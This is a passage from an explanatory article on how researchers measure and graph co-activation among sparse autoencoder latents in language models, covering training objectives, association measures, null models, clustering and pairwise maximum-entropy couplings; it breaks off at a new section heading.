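# Co-activation Statistics and Graphs of Sparse Autoencoder Latents

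## Sparse autoencoder latents and why some fire together

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to make them readable. It rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few learned directions from a set of thousands or millions. Each learned unit is called a latent, and researchers hope it stands for one concept a person could name, such as a weekday or a legal citation. Co-activation statistics count how often two latents are active on the same piece of text. In a graph of these counts, with latents as nodes and strong pairings as edges, the latents form pairs, small clusters and very large communities. Researchers study these groups for clues to how a model organises its concepts, but the groups can also come from the text or the autoencoder's training.

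The method is recent. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable units from a one-layer transformer. Less than a year later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations.

### From an activation vector to a list of latents

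A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Between two layers, the model's state at each token is a list of numbers called the activation vector. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, the vector has 768 entries. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap a little. This overlap does limited harm as long as few concepts are present at once.

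*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) spells out the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders. The network being studied computes features from its input, each feature has a single direction in activation space, features combine by addition, and only a small share of them is present at any moment. If these assumptions hold, recovering the directions from a large sample of activations is a long-studied problem called sparse dictionary learning.

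The autoencoder attacks it in two steps. An encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into one non-negative number per latent, and a decoder turns those numbers back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The column $d_i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. Latent $i$ is active, or fires, when $f_i(x) > 0$. An input's signature is the set of latents active on it.

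Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small over a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes the use of many latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Neither term requires latents to be meaningful or independent of each other, so if individual latents turn out to be interpretable, that is a by-product of sparsity.

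Sparsity penalties differ in how freely they let latents fire together. The oldest uses the L1 norm, the sum of all activations, together with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. This is easy to train, but the sum grows with the strength of each activation as well as the number of active latents, so training pulls every active latent below its proper value. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) replaced the ReLU with JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold, leaving values above it unchanged and setting values below it to zero. They penalize the number of active latents. Because this number changes in jumps, it gives no gradient for adjusting the thresholds, so they estimate the gradient of the average loss, which is smooth.

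TopK, the method of Gao and colleagues, drops the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) loosens the rule so that a batch of $n$ tokens shares a budget of $n \times k$ active latents. In one of the paper's dictionaries, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule.

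TopK makes co-activation harder to interpret. As Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) point out in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, a latent in a TopK dictionary can switch on only if another switches off, so some avoidance between latents results from the fixed number of active latents. With threshold methods, whether a latent fires on a token depends only on its own encoder weights and threshold, so latents compete during training but not when co-activations are counted.

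### Latents, features and three numbers

Early papers use "feature" for both what the autoencoder learned and what the model uses. To avoid this ambiguity, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) call the learned directions latents in *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. Bolik and colleagues make the same distinction, defining a feature as a concept the model operates on and a latent as a learned direction that may encode one. A latent can match a feature, cover part of one, or blend several, and its top-activating examples don't always show which.

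The full set of latents is called the dictionary, and the number of latents in it is its width. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The single-layer dictionaries of McDougall and colleagues have widths from about 16,000 to a million latents and target L0 values from 10 to 150. A latent's firing rate, or density, is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. L0 is the sum of all the firing rates, so in a dictionary of 16,000 latents with an L0 of 100, the average latent fires on about 0.6% of tokens.

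Firing rates vary widely around that average. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, while *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a latent dense if it fires on more than a tenth of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000 latents, or fewer than 80, fired this often. These latents matter disproportionately because a latent that is on much of the time co-fires with nearly every other latent. Firing rates also depend partly on design choices. For example, McDougall and colleagues added a penalty aimed at high-frequency latents.

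What the latents represent depends on the size of the dictionary. In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace one general latent as the dictionary grows. For instance, a single "weekday" latent may give way to one for each day. The narrow latents may be the real features, which lie close together in the model and which the smaller dictionary merged. Alternatively, the model may have a fairly small set of basic features, and the narrow latents may be frequent combinations of them, stored as single latents because sparsity training favors one active latent over two.

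### What a co-firing pair looks like

In the ideal case, each latent has one meaning and fires independently of the others. Latents $i$ and $j$, with firing rates $p_i$ and $p_j$, would then fire together on a fraction $p_i\,p_j$ of tokens. For example, two latents that each fire on 1% of tokens would fire together on one token in 10,000. A reader could study latents one at a time and describe a token just by listing its active latents.

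Weekday names give a small example of how this fails. GPT-2 has separate tokens for " Friday", with a leading space, and "Friday", without one, as at the start of a line. In the model's first layer, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found a latent that fires on " Friday" without any other latent from its cluster. On "Friday", the same latent fires together with a second one of about equal strength. That second latent also fires with the Monday latent on "Monday", and likewise for the other days. The natural reading is that one latent represents the day and the other represents the missing space, but the second fires only when there is a weekday for it to modify.

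### Where a co-firing group can come from

The simplest explanation, which we can call the text explanation, is that the concepts occur together in text. Words about courts and words about plaintiffs appear in the same documents, and a token such as "plaintiff" in a court report may well relate to both topics. If so, the latents may be entirely accurate, and even a perfect autoencoder would produce many associated pairs. This is consistent with the assumptions that Li and colleagues list, which include that few features occur at once but not that features occur independently of one another.

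The encoding explanation is that latents fire together because of how the model represents concepts. A model might build one concept from several parts, so that "blue square" is "blue" plus "square" and has no direction of its own. Or it might represent a concept in several dimensions at once. For this second case, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multi-dimensional feature as reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, or into parts that do not occur together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and separate directions for each breed of dog could be parts that do not occur together. A feature that cannot be split either way is irreducible. Position on a circle is the standard example, because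 the horizontal coordinate limits what the vertical one can be, and both are non-zero almost everywhere.

However, a group of latents can cover one multi-dimensional structure without any quantity varying continuously along it. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) examined the circle on which Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, arranges the days of the week. It found that the circle behaves like seven separate states, with no sign that the arcs between the days carry meaning.

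On the training explanation, the autoencoder creates the group of latents that fire together. One way it can do this is by splitting a single feature across many latents. Suppose the model has a two-dimensional feature and the dictionary assigns it two latents. Engels and colleagues argue that both must then be active to reconstruct the feature, so the sparsity penalty applies to both every time. If many latents point to different parts of the plane instead, fewer need to fire at any one point, and the total loss can fall. The latents then tile the plane, so those with neighbouring ranges fire together where the ranges overlap, and distant ones never do. A one-dimensional feature that is present on a large share of tokens also incurs the sparsity penalty often, and training can split it among latents that each fire on fewer tokens.

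The other reason latents fire together is that they mix features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes how a dictionary with too few latents blends parts of correlated features into the latents it has, which the paper calls hedging. Two latents that each contain part of a feature with no latent of its own can then both fire when that feature appears.

These accounts can all hold at once, and in practice they probably often do. For example, day names do lose their space in particular places on a page, GPT-2 may store the missing space as a separate component, and training produced one shared latent for it where seven, one per day, were possible. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, warn that raw co-activation does not distinguish latents that jointly encode one structure from concepts that merely appear together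 in the data. Telling them apart requires changing the dictionary or the model's computation.

### What each explanation predicts

**Widening the dictionary.** Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of allocation. With $N$ latents to share out, and $n_i$ of them assigned to feature $i$, the best dictionary minimises

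$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $p_i$ is how often the feature occurs and $L_i$ is the loss that remains on it. For a feature that is simply on or off, the first latent does all the work and a second gains nothing, so extra width goes to rarer features. The text explanation then predicts that an associated pair stays associated as the dictionary grows, provided the measure allows for changes in firing rate. If one of the latents splits, its narrower successors should share out the association between them.

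For a multi-dimensional feature, $L_i$ can keep falling as latents are added. The encoding explanation therefore predicts that, in a wider dictionary, the individual latents will be replaced by a larger group that spans the same subspace, with each latent covering a narrower range. It is harder to predict what happens to a concept built from parts. The latents for the parts should persist, but a wide dictionary also has room for a composite latent that represents the whole combination. Once "Friday without a space" has its own latent, the latents for "Friday" and "without a space" no longer need to fire together, although the model has not changed. A group's disappearance in a wider dictionary therefore does not by itself show that the group was an artefact.

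The training explanation also doesn't imply a single trend as autoencoders get wider. Hedging should fade as the missing features get their own latents, while tiling should become finer. Chanin and colleagues contrast hedging with absorption, in which a general latent stays off when a more specific one fires. Absorption gets worse with width, so two latents that should fire together would come to look mutually exclusive.

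If latents fire together because their concepts co-occur in the text, the same association should return when the training objective changes to an L1 penalty, JumpReLU or BatchTopK, provided the dictionary is wide enough to hold both concepts. TopK needs some allowance because it fixes the number of active latents. If they fire together because of how the model encodes a concept, the same subspace should return, but the latents may divide it differently. Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. In capture, a small fixed set of latents fires together on every value of the concept. In shattering, each latent covers its own region, so the latents rarely fire together. In dilution, many redundant latents overlap, and no compact set accounts for the whole concept. The same feature could therefore produce latents that often fire together in one dictionary and latents that rarely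 do in another.

If training created a group of latents that fire together, the group should change when the part of the loss that created it changes. Chanin and colleagues trace absorption to the sparsity penalty and hedging to the reconstruction loss. The Matryoshka objective is useful for testing this because it requires each of several nested subsets of the dictionary, from a small inner set up to the whole, to reconstruct the activation on its own. This works against absorption but should increase hedging, since the inner sets are in effect narrow dictionaries. A group's survival across objectives is limited evidence that training didn't create it, because all these methods combine squared reconstruction error with some limit on active latents, and a bias from that combination would appear in all of them.

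Ablating a latent means setting its activation to zero while the model runs. The autoencoder reconstructs the model's activation $x$ imperfectly as $\hat{x}$, so researchers first compute the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ and add it back. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) keeps $e$ fixed. The model then behaves exactly as before until a latent is ablated, and ablating latent $i$ removes only the vector $f_i(x)\,d_i$.

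If two latents fire together only because their concepts appear in the same documents, removing one should damage the output that depends on its concept and leave the other concept's output alone. Removing both should have roughly the sum of the two effects, but not exactly, because later layers can combine separate concepts. Latents for parts of a built-up concept may behave in much the same way. For example, without the space latent, "Friday" should still act as Friday. If the latents jointly represent a multi-dimensional feature, the effects should not add. Removing one latent moves the reconstructed point, perhaps towards a different day or to a place that corresponds to no day, and removing the concept requires removing the whole group.

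If training splits one feature into several latents, those latents should push the output in similar directions, and ablating one would weaken the effect but leave most of it. Ablating a latent contaminated by hedging should also impair behavior that its label doesn't describe. Ablation is therefore better at distinguishing latents that fire together because of the text from a single feature spread over several latents than at showing whether the model or the autoencoder spread it. A large effect shows that the model uses the directions in the group, but not whether it divides them up as the dictionary does.

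## How co-activation is measured and turned into a graph

To test any of these predictions, researchers first need to measure how strongly two latents go together. They decide when a latent counts as active and how close together two firings must be to count as joint. They then turn each pair's counts into a score, drop the weak scores, and look for groups among the remaining pairs. Researchers who make different choices can find different groups in the same dictionary.

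### Thresholds and windows

The simplest rule counts a latent as firing whenever its activation is above zero. Li and colleagues used a cut-off of 1 to reduce noise from weak activations, in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Clarke and colleagues used 1.5 on GPT-2 Small. Because latents differ in how large their activations usually are, a single cut-off removes almost all the firings of some latents and few of others.

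In BatchTopK dictionaries, whether a latent is active on a token also depends on the other tokens in the batch, so the same token can have different active latents on different runs. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, instead gave each latent its own fixed threshold, chosen using 5 million tokens to match the latent's firing rate under the batch rule as closely as possible. This makes the counts reproducible.

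A researcher might also want every unit to fire equally often, so that common ones don't dominate. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) does this for attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. It counts a head as active when its signal is above its median, so every head is active on half the examples. This method doesn't work for latents. A latent that fires on fewer than half of all tokens has a median activation of zero, so the rule counts it as active whenever its activation is above zero.

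The next choice is the window, the span of text in which two latents must both fire to count as co-active. Clarke and colleagues use a single token. Li and colleagues use blocks of 256 tokens, with at most four blocks from each of 50,000 documents. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) uses sentences from a textbook, and *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), a study of what a model learns from training data, uses whole text samples.

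Counting co-activations on the same token finds latents that describe the same word, while counting them within a block also finds latents that merely belong to the same passage. A wider window also raises the share of windows in which each latent fires. If firings were random, a latent active on 0.1% of tokens would appear in 23% of 256-token blocks, and one active on 1% of tokens would appear in 92%. Real firings cluster, so the true shares are lower, but a wide window still makes most latents look common. It also hides much of the competition between latents in TopK dictionaries, because TopK limits the number of active latents per token, not per passage.

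### Scoring a pair

Suppose latent A fires on 10,000 tokens in a sample of 1,000,000, latent B fires on 1,000, and both fire on 800. Then A fires without B on 9,200 tokens, B fires without A on 200, and neither fires on 989,800. If the two were independent, we would expect both to fire on 0.01 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 10 tokens. The pair is clearly associated, but how strongly depends on the association measure.

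In the table, $n$ is the number of tokens, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of tokens on which A and B fire, $n_{AB}$ is the number on which both fire, and $n_0$ is the number on which neither fires. The last column shows the score if B never fired without A, which is the strongest association these firing rates allow.

| Measure | Formula | This pair | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
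| Simple matching | $(n_{AB}+n_0)/n$ | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Jaccard | $n_{AB}/(n_A+n_B-n_{AB})$ | 0.078 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Dice | $2n_{AB}/(n_A+n_B)$ | 0.145 | 0.002 | 0.18 |
| Overlap | $n_{AB}/\min(n_A,n_B)$ | 0.80 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Lift | $n\,n_{AB}/(n_A n_B)$ | 80 | 1 | 100 |
| Pointwise mutual information | $\log_2(\text{lift})$ | 6.3 | 0 | 6.6 |
| Phi | $\dfrac{n\,n_{AB}-n_A n_B}{\sqrt{n_A(n-n_A)\,n_B(n-n_B)}}$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0.31 |

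Simple matching is the share of tokens on which the two latents are both on or both off. For sparse latents, almost all of these are tokens where both are off. A and B would still score 0.989 if they never fired together, so the measure is close to useless here.

Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one fires, so it ignores tokens on which neither fires. The score of 0.078 is low because A fires on 9,200 tokens without B. Clarke and colleagues chose Jaccard partly because they wanted to discount pairs in which one latent fires wherever the other does and in many other places too. Dice is a rescaling of Jaccard, $D = 2J/(1+J)$, and ranks pairs in the same order. The two can give different results only when an algorithm uses the scores themselves as edge weights.

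Overlap is the share of the rarer latent's firings that coincide with the other latent's. It is useful for finding narrow latents nested inside general ones, such as a latent for one weekday inside a latent for all weekdays. But common latents inflate it. A latent that fires on half of all tokens has an overlap of about 0.5 with any rarer latent that is statistically independent of it.

Lift is the number of times two latents fire together divided by the number expected if they fired independently. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of lift, so it is zero at independence and negative for pairs that fire together less than expected. Both are good at finding unexpected pairs. Lift can't exceed one divided by the firing rate of the more common latent, which also limits PMI. The maximum lift is 100 if that latent fires on 1% of tokens, but only 2 if it fires on half of them.

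Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two variables that are either on or off. It reaches 1 only if two latents fire on exactly the same tokens, which A and B can't do, because A fires ten times as often. With $p_A$ the larger firing rate, the ceiling is

$$\phi_{max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_B(1-p_A)}{p_A(1-p_B)}}$$

or 0.31 for this pair. Levinson points out that phi is normalised by firing rates, so a change in how often latents fire doesn't by itself change phi. That holds for independent latents, which stay at zero. It does not hold for associated ones. If B also fired on 10,000 tokens and shared 8,000 of them with A, the overlap would still be 0.80 but phi would rise from 0.25 to 0.80.

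Dividing phi by its ceiling gives 0.80 for A and B. This ratio is the overlap corrected for chance, (0.80 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01), so it measures nesting. Plain phi or Jaccard is better for finding near-duplicate latents, because a large gap in firing rates should then lower the score. Li and colleagues tried five of these measures (all but lift and PMI) and found that phi agreed best with the geometry of the decoder directions.

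*Anatomy of Post-Training* uses a measure that takes in all four combinations of on and off. Mutual information is how much knowing the state of one latent reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$MI(A,B) = H_A + H_B - H_{AB}$$

$H_A$ and $H_B$ are the entropy, or uncertainty, of each latent alone, and $H_{AB}$ is the entropy of the four combinations. The paper divides the result by $\sqrt{H_A H_B}$. A and B then score 0.15 out of a possible 0.22. Mutual information has no sign, so latents that fire together less often than chance also score above zero. The effect is tiny for latents this sparse, and A and B would score under 0.001 if they never fired together.

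All of these measures ignore how strongly a latent fires. The Pearson correlation of magnitudes uses the activations $a_t$ and $b_t$ on each token $t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(b_t-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t (b_t-\bar b)^2}}$$

The correlation between two latents' activations is high when they rise and fall together, and a few very strong activations can dominate it. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) joined latents in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B when this correlation exceeded 0.9 across the tokens of one prompt. The prompts were only a few sentences long. If two latents each fire once, on the same token, their correlation is exactly 1 whatever the magnitudes. On short prompts, the rule therefore comes close to joining any two latents that fire on the same few tokens.

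Bhalla and colleagues compared several measures on nine latents whose grouping they already knew, three each for colours, days and temperature. They checked which measures were high within a group and low between groups. Conditional co-activation and the couplings of a pairwise model from physics both did well. Conditional co-activation is the share of one latent's firings on which the other also fires, so it depends on direction (for A and B it is 0.08 one way and 0.80 the other). Pearson correlation of magnitudes and similarity of decoder directions both failed. The test was small, but the result is a reason not to use decoder similarity as a substitute for co-activation.

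### Chance, common latents and repeated text

Very common latents cause problems even before any statistics are computed, because they co-fire with nearly every other latent. Clarke and colleagues found an extreme case in Gemma 2 2B, where latents fired together on the special token that marks the start of a text. The resulting edges were so strong that the procedure for choosing a cut-off produced a very high value, so they excluded special tokens from the counts. Deng and colleagues removed every latent that fires on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) removes latents that are rarely active or nearly constant before it clusters the rest. Such filters are sensible, but removing common latents also rules out in advance that they belong to a group.

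Rare latents cause the opposite problem. If two independent latents each fire on 10 of a million tokens, their expected number of joint firings is 0.0001, so a single coincidence gives a lift of 10,000 and a phi of 0.10. A dictionary of 16,384 latents contains about 134 million pairs. If all its latents were this rare and independent, about 13,000 pairs would fire together by chance. Ranking pairs by lift or PMI would put these pairs far above A and B. A minimum count removes most of them. In one of its analyses, *Anatomy of Post-Training* drops latents that are active in fewer than 200 examples.

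Testing many pairs produces many false positives, even among latents that fire often. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate would pass about 6.7 million of them if all were unrelated. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), which builds graphs of ordinary neurons, keeps pairs whose correlation across 1,000 contexts is above 0.1 or below -0.1. That rule is reasonable for a small set of neurons, but on a dictionary of this size it would pass roughly 200,000 pairs by chance, assuming the correlations vary as they would for well-behaved variables.

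Levinson computed phi for about 209 million pairs of latents from GPT-2 Large and found that 75.7% were negative. The median was about −0.0005, and a long positive tail reached about 0.13, roughly half the 0.25 of the invented pair A and B. Keeping every positive pair would leave some 50 million edges, most of them very weak.

Repeated text is harder to deal with because the counts don't show it. The 800 joint firings of A and B could come from 800 different documents or from one long table. Neighbouring tokens share a topic and often a sentence, so a million tokens provide much less than a million independent pieces of evidence. Li and colleagues limit the problem by taking no more than 1,024 tokens from any document. *Anatomy of Post-Training* notes that its examples share topics, templates and sources, and keeps an effect (a difference between preferred and rejected responses, not a graph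 edge) only if it has the same sign in both halves of the data. The paper splits the data into odd and even rows, which is a fairly lenient check because any near-copies in adjacent rows end up in different halves. Keeping all examples from the same source in one half would be stricter.

Each of these problems calls for its own null model, a description of the counts expected with no real association. For common latents, it's enough to assume independent firing and compare the observed count with the expected count $n\,p_A\,p_B$, which Clarke and colleagues use as their baseline. This corrects for firing rates, but it gives only an average, which is little help with rare pairs when the average is, for example, 0.0001 joint firings.

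Shuffling the data shows the range of results that chance alone could produce. The researcher reassigns each latent's firings to random tokens, which keeps its firing rate but destroys its alignment with other latents, and then repeats the whole analysis. If the shuffled data produce 10,000 edges above the chosen cut-off, about that many edges in the real graph could be due to chance. This method accounts for both rare pairs and the number of pairs tested.

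A token-by-token shuffle also breaks up the runs of consecutive tokens on which latents fire, so it understates how much co-activation varies by chance. Shifting each latent's whole firing record by a random distance keeps most runs intact. Shuffling within documents preserves which documents each latent fires in, such as court reports, so any excess co-activation that remains must come from particular tokens. This helps rule out the text explanation, at least the version in which two latents merely share a topic.

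### From scores to groups

Papers use different rules to decide which scores are strong enough to become edges. *Anatomy of Post-Training* keeps the top 1% of pairs, which still leaves over 20 million edges among about 65,000 latents. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), which studies a model's raw activation coordinates, keeps the 20 strongest edges of each node. This prevents all the edges from being concentrated on a few well-connected nodes, but it also gives 20 edges to nodes that have only weak connections.

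Clarke and colleagues search for a cut-off that leaves no more than 200 latents in the largest connected piece of the graph. This rule keeps clusters small enough to inspect and works at any dictionary width. However, the cut-off differs between dictionaries, so a difference in their cluster sizes reflects differences in both co-activation and the cut-off.

Their clusters are connected components, meaning that two latents belong to the same cluster if any path of edges joins them. Deng and colleagues also use connected components. The only setting is the cut-off, but the method can put unrelated latents in the same cluster. If A has an edge to B and B has an edge to C, all three form one cluster even if A and C never fire together, so one stray edge can merge two large groups.

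Spectral clustering is less sensitive to stray edges. Let $A$ be the matrix of edge weights and $D$ the diagonal matrix of each latent's total edge weight. The method computes the normalised Laplacian, $L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$, and its eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. These eigenvectors place each latent in a low-dimensional space where strongly connected latents lie close together. A standard clustering algorithm, usually k-means, then divides the points into groups. Li and colleagues used spectral clustering to split their dictionary into groups they call lobes.

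The researcher has to choose the number of groups, and every latent is assigned to one of them even if it fits none of them. *NeuroCogMap* scores its clusterings partly on how highly a language model rates the cluster descriptions. This is a practical way to get a readable map, but because readability helped select the clusters, it is not independent evidence of structure in the model.

Community detection lets the algorithm settle the number of groups. It searches for the partition with the highest modularity:

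$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left[A_{ij} - \gamma\,\frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right]\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between latents $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total weight of the edges at $i$, and $m$ is the total weight in the graph. The term $\delta(c_i,c_j)$ is 1 if the two latents are in the same community and 0 otherwise. The fraction $k_i k_j/2m$ is also a null model, giving the expected weight between $i$ and $j$ if every latent kept its total weight but the edges joined at random. This expected weight is larger for a latent connected to most others, so an edge to such a latent adds little to the modularity.

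Consider a graph of six latents that form two triangles joined by a single edge, with all seven edges equally weighted. Finding connected components puts all six latents in one group. With $\gamma = 1$, modularity is $Q = 0$ if all six form one community and $Q = 0.36$ if each triangle is its own community, so maximising modularity separates the triangles.

Louvain, a widely used algorithm, moves latents one at a time to whichever neighbouring community raises $Q$ most. It then treats each community as a single node and repeats. The result depends on the order of the moves, so *No Clustering, No Routing* runs it 100 times and keeps the best partition. Louvain can also produce a community that is internally disconnected, which its successor, Leiden, prevents by adding a refinement step. *Anatomy of Post-Training* ran Leiden on its graph and kept 814 communities after discarding those with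 fewer than four latents.

The resolution $\gamma$ controls how finely the algorithm divides the graph. *ISBC* (2026), which turns text embeddings into a short code of on/off bits, joins the 43 pairs of bits with positive PMI and runs Leiden at several resolutions. It finds two communities at 0.5, three between 0.75 and 1.25, and four at 1.5 and 2. It is somewhat reassuring that the three-community result holds over a modest range, but the number of communities clearly depends on the resolution as well as the data. A positive $Q$ is weak evidence of real communities, since an algorithm that searches for the best partition finds one with positive $Q$ even in most random graphs. It is fairer to compare $Q$ with the best $Q$ found on shuffled firings than with zero.

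Positive PMI also leaves out every pair that fires together less often than chance would predict. If a pair never fires together, its PMI is minus infinity, which can't be used as an edge weight. *ISBC* draws the 77 pairs with negative phi on top of the finished graph, so they don't affect the communities.

### Direct and indirect association

Two latents can share a strong edge simply because each co-activates with a third. Suppose latent C fires on 10,000 of 1,000,000 tokens. On each of those tokens, A and B each fire half the time, independently of each other, and neither fires anywhere else. A and B then fire together on about 2,500 tokens, compared with 25 expected by chance, and their phi coefficient is about 0.50. But among the tokens where C fires, knowing whether A fires doesn't help predict whether B fires.

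Partial correlation removes what C accounts for:

$$\rho_{AB\mid C} = \frac{\rho_{AB}-\rho_{AC}\,\rho_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{AC}^2)(1-\rho_{BC}^2)}}$$

In this example, A and B each have a correlation of 0.705 with C. The product of these correlations is 0.50, the same as the correlation between A and B, so the partial correlation between A and B given C is zero. *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model* (2020) gives a similar example with Gaussian (bell-curve) variables, in which the correlation is 1/3 but the partial correlation is zero. With many variables, the inverse of the covariance matrix yields all the partial correlations at once, each controlling for all the other variables.

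Conditioning on a third variable can create edges as well as remove them. *A Tutorial on Regularized Partial Correlation Networks* (2016) warns that this happens when the third variable is a common effect of the other two. If C fires exactly when A or B does, then on tokens where C fires, B must be firing whenever A is not. A and B then appear negatively associated on those tokens even if they are independent overall. General latents that fire with several narrower ones could easily produce this pattern.

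For Gaussian variables, a zero partial correlation means that two variables are independent given all the rest. Bhalla and colleagues object that latents are nothing like Gaussian: most activations are zero, none are negative, and TopK fixes how many are active. They turn instead to the pairwise maximum-entropy model, which physicists call the Ising model. It describes each latent as $s_i = +1$ when active and $-1$ when silent, and gives every signature the probability

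$$P(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j\Big)$$

The field $h_i$ sets how readily latent $i$ fires on its own, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ is the direct link between $i$ and $j$. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This distribution has the greatest entropy of all those with the observed firing rates and joint firing rates, so it adds no structure beyond pairs.

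The pairwise model was used in neuroscience before it was applied to latents. In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, Schneidman, Berry and colleagues recorded 40 cells in a salamander's retina and noted whether each cell fired in each 20-millisecond window. Most pairs had correlations between −0.02 and 0.1, but ten cells fired together several times a minute. If the cells had fired independently, this would be expected once every three weeks. In groups of ten cells, the pairwise model captured about 90% of the total correlation. Weak edges can therefore add up to strong collective patterns, which is a reason to be cautious about discarding them.

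In the same recordings, the coupling between two cells could differ considerably from their correlation. In one group, cells A and B had a correlation of 0.11 but a coupling of only −0.02, because both had strong couplings (0.52 and 0.70) to cell C. In another group, two cells had a positive coupling of 0.13 but a correlation of about zero, because a third cell had a positive coupling to one and a negative coupling to the other, and the effects cancelled out.

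Fitting the model to a whole dictionary is a serious computation. $Z$ is a sum over every possible signature, which is $2^{16,384}$ terms for 16,384 latents. *Minimax entropy* (2025) calls the task of finding the fields and couplings notoriously difficult. It proposes keeping only the most informative correlations, and it has an exact, efficient solution when these form certain sparse networks, such as trees. The more common shortcut is pseudo-likelihood, which avoids $Z$ by predicting one latent at a time from all the others:

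$$P(s_i=+1 \mid \text{the rest}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-2(h_i+\sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}s_j)\big)}$$

This is a logistic regression with a penalty on the couplings to guard against overfitting. The attention-head study fitted its 128 to 256 heads this way, using 2,000 examples. A dictionary of 32,768 latents would have about 537 million couplings, so getting enough data becomes as much of a concern as computing time.

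Bhalla and colleagues first applied the model to artificial data. They summed points from 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices, and trained TopK dictionaries of 512 latents on the sums. After fitting the couplings, they ran Louvain on their absolute values, so that latents with a strong tendency not to activate together could also share a community. This matters when latents divide a shape into separate regions, because their couplings are then mostly negative. The communities matched the true shapes best when about 8 to 16 latents were active at once. When fewer were active, different shapes shared latents, and when more were active, single shapes broke into several groups.

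They then used a BatchTopK dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B. The method recovered separate communities for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one that tracks uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. They still describe such recovery as unreliable, because many latents respond to more than one thing and blur the couplings. They judged the couplings mainly by whether the communities made geometric sense. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (Meshulam and Bialek, 2024) explains a further check used in neuroscience. The pair statistics fix every parameter, so the model's predictions about larger groups are a real test, and in some networks those predictions have been very accurate. The same test on latents would compare how often three or more are predicted to fire together with how often they do.

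Bhalla and colleagues seem to overstate how well the couplings separate shared structure from mere co-occurrence in text, because the model can discount a shared topic only if some latent represents it. If the dictionary has no latent for court reports, the latents for courts and plaintiffs keep a direct coupling even though they co-occur only because court reports mention both. Couplings from TopK dictionaries are also doubtful because the theorem that equates a zero coupling with conditional independence requires every signature to have nonzero probability, and TopK allows only signatures with exactly $k$ active latents. The states of all the other latents therefore determine the state of the last one. BatchTopK relaxes this constraint, which makes the couplings from the Llama dictionary easier to trust than those from the artificial data.

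## Theory and toy models: what training does to correlated features

Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so researchers can't check co-firing latents against the true features. In a toy model, they choose a few feature directions and decide how often each feature fires and with which others. They add up the directions of the active features and train a sparse autoencoder on the sums. They can then compare the latents with the true features, and the latents' co-activation with the co-activation they built into the data.

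### When one feature implies another

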